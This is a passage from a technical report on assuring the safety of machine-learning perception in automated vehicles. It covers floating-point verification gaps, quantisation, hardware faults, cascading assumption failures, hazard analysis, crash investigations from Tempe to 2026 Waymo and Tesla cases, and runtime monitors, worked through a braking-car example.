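A network adds up many products for each intermediate result, and a graphics processor does much of this in parallel. The order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software library and even how many images the processor handles at once. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that some software automatically picks the fastest algorithm, and that ONNX, the file format most verifiers read, doesn't record the order of operations. The verifier checks the network in the ONNX file, and that file may be a translation of the original program. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the running one the *implementation gap*.

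### Certified images with wrong answers

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can produce false certificates. They trained one small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network had two layers that scan the image for patterns and two that combine the results. The verifier was MIPVerify, which is meant to be complete. The researchers took 32 certified images from each collection and dimmed them until MIPVerify could only just certify them. They then searched the certified region around each dimmed image for one that the running network would classify differently.

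They repeated the search with each of five common ways of doing the same calculation and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those successes. The photographs were far more vulnerable than the digits, with 66 successes against 16.

CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so its conservatism prevented false certificates here. Jia and Rinard could still get false certificates from CROWN when they designed the network themselves.

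They discuss several remedies:

- Verify a slightly larger region than the one claimed. This is cheap but gives no guarantee, because some networks amplify rounding errors.
- Use exact arithmetic in both the verifier and the network. This would probably be too slow, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.
- Round every bound outwards, so that it allows for the worst rounding error. This is more practical, but the result holds only for a particular way of running the network.
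- Restrict the network's values to a coarse grid. If the steps are more than twice the largest possible error, rounding to the grid removes the error completely. Researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

### The same network on different machines

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the running network is a different mathematical object from the one verifiers examine. Let f(x) be the output in exact arithmetic and $r(x, \mathcal{E})$ the set of possible outputs in a deployment environment $\mathcal{E}$, which includes the hardware, software, number format and order of operations. A proof about f(x) doesn't cover every member of $r(x, \mathcal{E})$.

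Rounding outwards doesn't solve this by itself, because the machine may do the operations in a different order from the verifier. A verifier that calculates 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 from left to right makes no rounding error, so its range is from 1 to 1. A machine that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier follows the machine's order and rounds outwards, it gets a range from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

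To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a digit-recognition network so that its behaviour depended on the number format or the order of addition. The altered versions classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One version went from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor and library when the processor handled ten images at a time instead of one. They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 images. In the table, a set-up counts as misled if it failed to detect the hidden behaviour every time.

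| What the altered network responds to | Environments in which it failed | Verifier set-ups misled |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The last network never failed in the tested environments, but it would fail if numbers were added in certain other orders. A verifier that is sound for unknown environments should therefore have rejected it.

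Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier will have to know the environment in detail and follow its exact order of operations, though they don't offer a finished remedy. Engineers would then have to fix that order on the machine, and might have to verify the model again after changing a chip, a library or the number of images per batch. Verifying the model for every possible order would be much harder, because simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always give the most extreme result.

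### Attack or accident?

In these experiments, somebody altered the network or searched for an unfavourable input. Murray's work helps to show what happens without such interference. He used three ordinarily trained networks to test a verifier that calculates in exact arithmetic. He found false certificates, but only for regions with a radius of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, he searched near every certified test image for one that the running network would classify differently, and found none.

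The result changed when he altered the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training. The altered digit network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For the other two networks, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. The verifier couldn't distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they differed mainly in their rounding errors. A team therefore has more reason to worry about false certificates if it downloads a trained network from a stranger than if it trains its own.

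Rounding alone might change the class of about one image in ten million. This rough calculation assumes that rounding shifts the gap between the two highest scores by up to one millionth, and that the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10. At ten images a second, that is about one image in 280 hours of driving. The two highest scores for that image would have been almost equal anyway, and the braking car needs to recognise the pedestrian in only one of ten images.

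Other differences between platforms can be much larger. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training on different platforms, and a 6% difference for a whole image-recognition pipeline. Neither figure measures the effect of rounding in a finished network, because the first comes from repeating the training and the second includes camera noise and image processing.

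### The cost of allowing for rounding

Murray's own method adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz check:

$$m > L\varepsilon + D$$

D is an upper bound on how much rounding can reduce the gap, both at the checked image and anywhere within ε of it. The method can lower D by measuring the network's rounding errors against a more precise calculation before deployment. The table gives the share of test inputs that the method certifies in the 32-bit format.

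| Data | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The drawback is small for simple images but considerable for photographs. Each check takes a few milliseconds. The method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the separate program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

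Engineers could instead verify the code that the machine runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools reached a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. The largest networks had only 170,000 parameters.

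Even deciding whether a counterexample is valid can depend on the machine. The organisers of the 2026 verification competition ran every proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the software. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that although this makes the verdicts repeatable, borderline cases might come out differently on another system.

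### Reduced precision

Developers often *quantise* a trained network, converting its numbers to a smaller format such as 8-bit integers, to save time, memory and power. Integers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits into the available space, so quantisation removes the uncertainty caused by the order of addition. But it produces a different network, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply.

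Converting a model to lower-precision numbers can change very few of its predictions. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that when 210 trained versions of an image classifier were converted to 8-bit integers, only 240 of 964,920 predictions changed. In all 240 cases, the original network's top scores were nearly tied.

Ordinary tests can miss accuracy lost when a model is converted to 4-bit numbers. In *Recti-Q* (2026), image classifiers kept almost the same accuracy on standard test images, but one lost more than four percentage points on sketches. A car's detector could likewise pass its usual test after conversion but perform worse than before in unfamiliar conditions.

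Reduced precision can also damage one ability much more than others. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) describes a language model that stored its working memory of a text as 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The model still wrote plausible English, but it found a particular fact in a long text in 5–10% of trials, compared with 39–66% at full precision. A version that limited the error as it ran, returning to higher precision when necessary, matched the full-precision model on this task.

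Engineers can also test the converted network in the software that runs it. *ProCerDCL* (2026) applied a statistical check to two finished 8-bit programs and reached a verdict for 199 of 200 inputs. But its guarantee concerns randomly chosen disturbances, and deliberate attacks succeeded for 55.3% of inputs on one program and 65.3% on the other.

### Correct but late

A proof that the output is correct doesn't cover when it arrives. The braking car takes an image every 100 ms. If its computer is busy and needs 130 ms to process each one, a queue builds up and each result is delayed 30 ms more than the one before. By the tenth image, the extra delay is 270 ms, in which the car travels about 4 m.

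If the software skipped old images and always processed the newest, the delay would stop growing, but the detector would examine only seven or eight images out of ten. Engineers have to include either the longer delay or the lost images in the braking calculation. Forcing the machine to add numbers in a fixed order, as a proof may require, can also slow it down.

### Faults in the hardware

A processor can also produce a wrong number without stopping or reporting an error. Radiation, unstable voltage or a signal that arrives too late can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. *AFarePart* (2025) distinguishes such temporary faults from permanent defects, and faults in intermediate results from faults in stored weights. A flipped bit in an intermediate result normally corrupts the network's output for one image, and the braking car still has nine others to use, but one in a stored weight can affect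 the output for every image until the computer reloads the network.

In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of bit flips in a detailed simulation of an 8-bit neural-network processor. They flipped one randomly chosen bit at a random moment and compared the result with a fault-free run. The accumulator, which adds up results in 32-bit numbers, was the most sensitive part.

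| Network and data | Highest chance that one flipped bit changes the class |
|---|---|
| Simple three-layer network, MNIST digits | about 25% |
| LeNet, a small image network, MNIST digits | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | up to 30% |

Faults in most of the 8-bit parts rarely mattered because a flipped bit can't change an 8-bit number by much, whereas a flipped high bit in a 32-bit number can change a sum enormously. Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's advantage on digits to its greater redundancy. They suggest it was more sensitive to faults on photographs because it was less accurate there (70.8%, against 98.6% on digits) and so had less margin for error.

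These percentages are the chances that a network outputs the wrong class after a fault, so engineers still need to know how often faults occur. The percentages may not apply to another network, since sensitivity varies greatly between layers and number formats, as *RAPID-DNN* (2026) notes. Fault rates from reprogrammable prototype chips also can't be applied directly to finished products, according to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026).

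Permanent defects cause repeated errors. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) reports that accuracy fell noticeably as more multipliers became faulty in a neural-network processor emulated on a reprogrammable chip. In a car, such a defect could affect all ten images of a pedestrian.

### What the ISO 26262 targets cover

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It assigns each safety goal a level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well people could control it. The standard gives numerical targets for random hardware failures at levels B to D, though the targets are recommendations at level B.

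| Level | Dangerous random hardware failures per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below 10⁻⁸ | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The hourly rate is an average over the vehicle's operating life and covers all the hardware behind a safety goal, so a processor can account for only part of it. The single-point fault metric is roughly the share of the hardware's failure rate that is harmless or covered by a protective mechanism. The latent fault metric measures how well the design avoids unnoticed faults that do no harm until a second fault occurs.

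If a processor has 5 × 10⁻⁷ potentially dangerous faults per hour and a protective mechanism catches 99% of them, 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour remain, which is within the level D target if the other hardware adds little. Even on perfectly working hardware, the detector might miss a pedestrian in all ten images once in every million approaches. At ten approaches an hour, this would happen 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or 2,000 times as often as the remaining hardware faults. A better processor would not reduce that rate, because the processor is already computing the network's outputs correctly.

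A common safeguard is to run the same program on two processors and compare the results. If a bit flips in one of them, the results differ and a car can respond. The comparison can't detect a network's failure to recognise a pedestrian, because both processors produce the same wrong answer.

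## How does a failed assumption in one layer undermine the others?

Running a program on two processors protects a car against a flipped bit because the fault stays in one of them. Many false assumptions have effects well beyond their own layer. They spread by four routes, which can combine:

- *Shared cause*: one event makes assumptions in several layers false. Heavy rain makes the road slippery, wets the lens and produces images unlike those in the test set.
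- *Passed-on error*: one part's output is another part's input. If the speed sensor reads 15 m/s when the car is travelling at 16.5 m/s, the software calculates the stopping distance correctly from a wrong number.
- *Outdated evidence*: a change in one layer removes the support for an assumption in another. After a camera replacement, the detector's old test results may or may not still apply.
- *Feedback*: the system changes its own surroundings. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop for them, more people may step out 20 m ahead of a car that needs 26.25 m to stop.

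In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) discuss similar cascades in AI agents, using a stack of eleven layers with hardware at the bottom and the agent's decisions at the top. They expect failures to spread upwards more often than downwards, because the upper layers depend on the lower ones. But a poor decision at the top can also make a weakness further down more harmful. They offer no data on how often either happens. The braking car is an example of a poor decision at the top. If its software chooses to drive at 18 m/s instead of 15, the car needs 36 m to stop on a dry road, and only three images come early enough for it to stop in time, although the detector is no worse than before.

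### Rain on the road and in the picture

Suppose that on a wet road the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 6. The stopping distance from 15 m/s becomes

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 4} = 7.5 + 28.1 \approx 35.6 \text{ m}$$

The images taken at 40, 38.5 and 37 m still come early enough for the car to brake in time, but the next one, at 35.5 m, is slightly too late. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of images, independently, it misses all three with probability 10⁻³. On a dry road, where ten images came early enough, the probability was 10⁻¹⁰. The car now fails to brake in time ten million times as often, even though every test result about the detector is still correct.

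Rain can also make people harder to see. The table shows what happens if rain means the detector can first recognise a pedestrian at 35 m instead of 40 m.

| Road | Recognition from 40 m | Recognition from 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, braking at 6 m/s² | 10 images, all missed with probability 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 images, all missed with probability 10⁻⁶ |
| Wet, braking at 4 m/s² | 3 images, all missed with probability 10⁻³ | No image in time |

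With both effects, the car can't stop in time even if the detector works perfectly within its range. When the detector recognises the pedestrian at 35 m, the car still hits them at about 2.2 m/s (8 km/h), and faster if recognition comes later.

Two teams could each test for rain and still miss a hazard if each compares its own wet result with the other team's dry one. The brake engineers find that the car stops in 35.6 m on a wet track, which is within the detector's dry range of 40 m. The perception engineers find that the detector's range falls to 35 m in rain, which is more than the 26.25 m the car needs to stop on a dry track. Both results look safe, but in rain the car needs 0.6 m more to stop than the detector's range allows.

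Slowing down helps with both effects. At 12 m/s (43 km/h), the car stops within 24 m on the wet road and travels only 1.2 m between images, so a range of 35 m again gives the detector ten images in which to find the pedestrian. If it still misses 10% of images independently, the probability of missing all ten is back to 10⁻¹⁰. If rain raises the miss rate to 30%, the probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. However, the car can only slow down in time if it has identified the road as wet before it meets the pedestrian.

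### Replacing a camera

Rain passes, but a replacement part can affect every later journey. Suppose a workshop fits the braking car with a newer, sharper camera, 1.5 m above the road. The software estimates a pedestrian's distance from the angle θ at which their feet appear below the horizontal:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1.5}{\tan\theta}$$

For a person 28 m away, the angle θ is about 3.1°. If the new camera points one degree lower than the software assumes, the person's feet appear one degree too high in the picture, and the software calculates a distance of about 42 m. Software that brakes at a calculated 30 m then waits until the pedestrian is really about 22 m away, and the car hits them at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Even a quarter of a degree of tilt causes more than the 2.25 m of error that the braking rule can tolerate. This is a passed-on error, because the wrong mounting angle leads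 to a wrong distance, which makes the car brake too late. The workshop can prevent it by recalibrating the camera.

Recalibration doesn't update the evidence, which came from the old camera. The detector learned from that camera's pictures and may depend on their colours or noise, much as the pneumonia program depended on the type of X-ray machine. The data assumption that the test images resemble the images in use is therefore no longer supported. Without it, the 10% miss rate, the 40 m range, any error margins calculated from past errors, and any robustness proofs for regions around the old images can't be relied on for the new camera.

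The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ depended on these measurements. Suppose a new test finds that the detector misses 20% of images and first recognises people at 36 m. Seven images then come early enough on a dry road, and the chance of missing all of them is

$$0.2^7 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 130,000 times the old figure. The new camera might equally turn out to be better than the old one. Until somebody tests it, the team has no basis for either number.

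To limit the work, engineers could mount both cameras on one car and compare the detector's results on the same scenes. They also need to know which results to repeat, and they can easily find out only if the safety case records which camera took each set of images. A sharper camera also produces more pixels. If these take an extra tenth of a second to process, the timing assumption fails too, and the car loses one of its ten images.

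### Following a chain from cause to failure

Simon Burton, in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts an older model from dependability engineering, in which a fault leads to an error inside the system and the error may lead to a failure. For a learned component, the chain has five links:

1. A *cause*, such as too few training images of people in heavy rain.
2. An *insufficiency* in the trained model, which therefore recognises such people poorly.
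3. A *triggering condition* that exposes the insufficiency, such as a cloudburst.
4. An *error* in the model's output, which doesn't include the pedestrian.
5. A *failure*, if the rest of the system doesn't compensate and the car acts unsafely.

Engineers can break the chain during design, such as by balancing the training data, or during operation, such as by comparing the camera's output with radar. Burton wants them to estimate the share of errors that each operational check catches, separately for each type of error. False alarms are often easier to filter out than missed pedestrians, so the design has to do more to prevent misses. He also asks engineers to look for factors that weaken the checks. For example, if a radar comparison catches 90% of missed pedestrians in dry weather, engineers should find out whether it catches as many in rain.

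One of his examples is a requirement that the detector recognise every pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of *N* images. For the braking car, *N* would be ten on a dry road and three on a wet one. A detector could meet the requirement with *N* = 10 but fail it when a wet road lowers *N* to three, so the people who set *N* need to talk to those who measure grip.

Burton also writes the component's assume-guarantee contract as a formula:

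$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions A, the output M(*i*) must satisfy the guarantee G. Since nobody can check every input, he accepts a system if G holds with a high enough probability among the inputs that satisfy A. Inputs that don't satisfy A are left out of this calculation. Suppose that A excludes heavy rain, that 5% of approaches nevertheless take place in heavy rain, and that the car can't stop in time in any of those. The overall probability of a collision is then

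$$0.95 \times 10^{-10} + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 5\%$$

The car meets its contract and still hits one pedestrian in 20. Burton notes that the safety case needs further arguments that the assumptions are true and stay true, but he doesn't develop those arguments. He also leaves computer faults to existing standards. His model is most useful for chains of failures that begin in the data or the learned function, and engineers have to add those that begin in the brakes or the processor.

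### Asking what could deviate

Hazard and operability analysis (*HAZOP*), which chemical engineers have used since the 1970s, starts with the parts of a system. A team of experts divides a plant into units, called nodes, and combines the properties of each node with *guide words* such as "no", "less" or "early". For a pipe, the team might consider "less flow" and ask what could reduce the flow, what harm might follow and how to prevent it.

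*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends the HAZOP method to learned components by applying it at three levels. The system level covers users, hardware and data links. The lifecycle level covers the steps in building the component, such as collecting and labelling data. The inner level covers the parts of the learned model. The paper also adds guide words, including "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (altered by an attacker).

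Qi and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" on the link from the camera makes the vehicle's path erratic, because the current pushes it about. An acoustic guidance system could take over. At the lifecycle level, a "wrong label" makes the detector less accurate. They call this a latent hazard, because it can't cause an accident until the detector's output reaches the vehicle's controls. At the inner level, an unsuitable setting can make the network discard details of the image.

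The team connects the levels by comparing guide words. For example, "no action" at one level and "no localisation" at another share the word "no", so the team asks whether one causes the other. Qi and colleagues concede that this works only when the experts choose identical words, and two experts may describe the same cause differently. They also sketch a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The probabilities in the sketch are only illustrative, and experts would have to supply them for a real vehicle.

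A team applying the method to the braking car would list the deviations "less braking" and "less recognition range", and would probably name rain as a cause of both. However, the team discusses one deviation at a time. Either deviation alone leaves the car some chance of stopping, so the team could judge both tolerable without considering what happens when they occur together.

A *fault tree* is better suited to combinations. Engineers start with the accident and work backwards, asking at each step which events could cause it. An OR gate joins events that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins events that must occur together. In the rain example, an AND gate would join "the car needs more than 35 m to stop" and "the detector's range is at most 35 m". If each is true in 5% of approaches, multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25% for both, but if the same rain causes both, the true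 figure is 5%. The engineers can correct the tree by replacing the two events with the single event "heavy rain", if they have noticed the connection.

Fault trees also have difficulty with the other routes. A new camera can change many of the probabilities in a tree without changing its diagram, so an old tree may look valid when it isn't. A tree also can't represent feedback, such as an accident-free year making pedestrians bolder, because it runs in one direction, from causes to the accident.

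### Dependencies that nobody listed

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the connection. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the same Fraunhofer institute as Burton's model, considers what remains uncertain after such an analysis. It uses a four-level scale, shown here with examples from the braking car.

| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example |
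|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance itself | Whether the detector misses the pedestrian in the next image |
| 2 | Limited confidence in a measured probability | The measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be 11% |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence | The test contains hardly any images of heavy rain |
| 4 | Unknown relationships | Something nobody has thought of affects both the brakes and the camera |

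Statistical margins cover only the first two levels. A larger test of the same kind would narrow the margin around the 10% estimate, but it wouldn't add the missing rainy conditions or reveal an unknown relationship. The true failure rate can therefore differ from the estimate by much more than the margin indicates.

According to the same paper, the system can't resolve complete ignorance, so somebody with other knowledge of the system and its surroundings has to. It recommends simplifying the problem by restricting where people use the system or changing the requirement. If nobody can fully define a pedestrian, for instance, developers could require the car to detect all obstacles, human or not. It also recommends collecting observations after deployment. When these contradict an assumption, the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the developers have a new safety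 argument. This is sensible, but the contradicting observation may come from an accident.

Xing and Lin recommend explicitly mapping the dependencies between layers and having the teams responsible for different layers agree on their design assumptions. For the braking car, the teams could review all their assumptions for each event, such as rain, frost or a power dip, and for each planned change. The brake and perception engineers would then discuss the effects of rain together. The map would still omit any connection that neither team knows about.

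### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The findings about the crash come from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Accident investigators don't usually sort assumptions into layers, so identifying the failed assumption in a real case requires interpretation.

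According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car approached at 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting. The software detected a woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking system could no longer avoid it within its specified response limits. The system was also designed not to use emergency braking just to reduce the severity of an impact, and relied on the human operator instead. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

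The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed include the Uber group's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

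Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation adds that the software kept changing the woman's label, so it could not predict her path, and that it detected the emergency only 1.2 s before the impact. The report lists "pedestrian" among the labels, which conflicts with the NTSB's finding.

The failed environmental assumption was probably that people cross at crosswalks. The algorithm also wrongly assumed that an object's label stays stable enough to predict its path, so errors in the label caused errors in the predicted path and then in the braking. Detection came early. At 45 mph, a car covers about 113 m in 5.6 s, and it would need 44 m to stop if it had the same delay and brakes as the braking car. In 1.2 s it covers only 24 m, which is less than that stopping distance.

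The design also assumed that the operator would be watching. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Software that drives well most of the time makes its supervisor less attentive, so the human backup was not independent of the software.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim to the agency that its later software would have identified the woman and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Braking for any large object on a possible collision course, however the software labeled it, might also have prevented her death, but would have caused more false alarms.

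### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 m), Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

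The technical findings about the crash come from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Koopman (2024) describes the published material as a redacted technical analysis by Exponent and a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel about who knew and said what. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, so this was not an independent public investigation like the one in Tempe.

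Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The Cruise car then failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management, 2024). It classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

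The rule for pulling over seems to have relied on the environmental assumption that nobody is in the way after a side impact. The software had no direct evidence of this and inferred it from its classification of the collision. The errors about the point of impact and the car's position arose in the platform and the algorithms that interpret its sensors. They affected the choice of manoeuvre, and a measure meant to make the car safer caused further injury.

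The car was tracking the woman correctly before the collision, so a more accurate detector would not have helped at that point. If a car loses sight of a person just before or after an impact, a better safeguard might be to keep it still until a human has checked, though some cars would then block traffic after harmless bumps.

The aftermath also shows that learning from accidents depends on disclosure, because regulators can't review a false assumption if the company doesn't tell them how it led to harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledged this in its own statement.

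### Floodwater and glare, 2026

In two recent American cases, the problem lay partly in how the car responded to a limitation, not only in what it could see. In one, on April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates US vehicle safety.) Nobody was hurt. Waymo restricted its operations the same day and later recalled the software, affecting up to 3,791 vehicles or driving systems (NHTSA, 2026).

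The failed assumption appears to be about the environment, namely that water on such a road is shallow enough to drive through slowly. The perception system detected a possible danger, but the software's response was suitable only for shallow water. Stopping would have prevented the harm to the car, though a car that stops at every puddle would obstruct traffic. According to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. These measures keep cars away from floods but don't improve their ability to judge depth.

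A second Waymo recall shows how avoiding one hazard can lead a car into another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they fail to recognise the zone or because they give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The other case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar from its cars, and it developed software to detect when the cameras can't see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's analysis,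 a later update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine.

NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 but has not established a defect. Its July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to an "alleged defect". In the letter, NHTSA asks how far the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and requests any validation done in poor visibility before or after the switch to cameras alone.

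If the agency's concerns are justified, the failed assumption is an algorithmic one, that the software will detect poor camera visibility in time to warn the driver. Glare would then both hide the road ahead and impair the check that should reveal the problem. The National Academies warn of this weakness in general terms.

Dropping radar may also make earlier test evidence outdated, because tests in fog with both radar and cameras don't show how the cameras perform alone. NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that some may be missing from the count. The system could have given drivers more time to react by slowing down as visibility fell or warning them earlier, but only if it had recognised the conditions.

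## Can a system detect that its assumptions have failed?

Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility is a *monitor*, a part that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. AMLAS asks developers to monitor their key assumptions while the system is in use. How well they can do this depends on whether the car can measure the assumed condition or has to infer it.

| Assumption about the braking car | What the car can measure | What it still doesn't know |
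|---|---|---|
| The processor stays below its temperature limit | The temperature | Very little, if the thermometer works |
| The camera loses at most three of any ten images | Gaps in the time stamps | Whether the next image will arrive |
| The road allows braking at 6 m/s² | Wheel slip in gentle braking, air temperature, rain | The grip in hard braking further ahead |
| The images resemble the test images | A statistical distance between them | Whether the difference matters to the detector |
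| The detector reports the right distance | Agreement with radar or with earlier images | The true distance |

Even a direct measurement may come too late. A timer, for example, can show that a result has missed its deadline only after the deadline has passed. The limit on lost images allows an earlier warning because the software can count the losses among the last ten images. The assumption still holds at the third loss, so the car can slow down before a fourth loss breaks it.

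The last two assumptions in the table are harder to check because the car relies on the detector to estimate the distance to the pedestrian and doesn't know the true distance. It can still look for contradictions. The car moves 1.5 m between images, so the reported distance to a pedestrian standing still should fall by about 1.5 m each time. If it rises from 34 m to 38 m, something is wrong. But a detector that overestimates every distance by 5 m passes this check, and that error is enough to make the car brake too late.

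### Unusual inputs

Many monitors check for inputs unlike the training data. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers before giving its answer, and one common method measures how far a new image's list is from those of the training images. Another method trains a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, and treats a badly rebuilt image as unusual. A third uses the original network's confidence score, although networks can be wrong with high confidence. In each case, developers choose a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses it.

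Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that how unusual an input is does not determine whether it is dangerous. For example, a detector may easily recognise a pedestrian in front of a bright pink house, even if nothing in the training set looks similar. The same detector may miss a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, even if thousands of training images look similar.

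Suppose a detector processes 10,000 images, 500 of them unusual, and gets 50 of the unusual images and 150 of the familiar ones wrong. A monitor that flagged every unusual image and no others would catch only 50 of the 200 errors, and 450 of its 500 alarms would be for images the detector had handled correctly. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch rather than by how well they recognise unusual inputs.

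They still want developers to test a monitor separately on each kind of threat that a safety analysis identifies, because the monitor may detect one kind and miss another. Which responses can work also depends on the kind of threat. If a camera produces noisy images, software may be able to clean them up, or the car can use a spare camera. If a detector trained on summer images fails to recognise people in winter coats, a spare camera doesn't help, because it shows the same coats. If a dog crosses the road and the detector has no class for dogs, a better image won't let it classify the dog correctly, so the car needs a response that doesn't depend on the correct class.

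### Estimating the chance of an error

A monitor can estimate how likely the detector is to be wrong in the present conditions, rather than whether an image is unusual. Kläs and colleagues developed *uncertainty wrappers* for this purpose. A wrapper is separate software around the learned component. It leaves the component's output unchanged and adds an estimate of the chance that the output is wrong.

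The wrapper uses factors the car can observe, such as rain, darkness and the size of the object in the image. A *decision tree*, a series of simple questions about these factors, sorts the test images into groups with similar error rates. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 4,000 pedestrians in dry daylight and 30 of 1,000 on rainy nights. The measured rates are 0.5% and 3%, but the wrapper reports upper limits at 95% confidence, which are about 0.7% and 4%. On a rainy night, it attaches the 4% limit to every output.

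A second part estimates whether the car is within the conditions that the developers tested. If this probability is 98%, and the wrapper cautiously treats every answer outside those conditions as wrong, the total uncertainty on a rainy night is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.96 \approx 5.9\%$$

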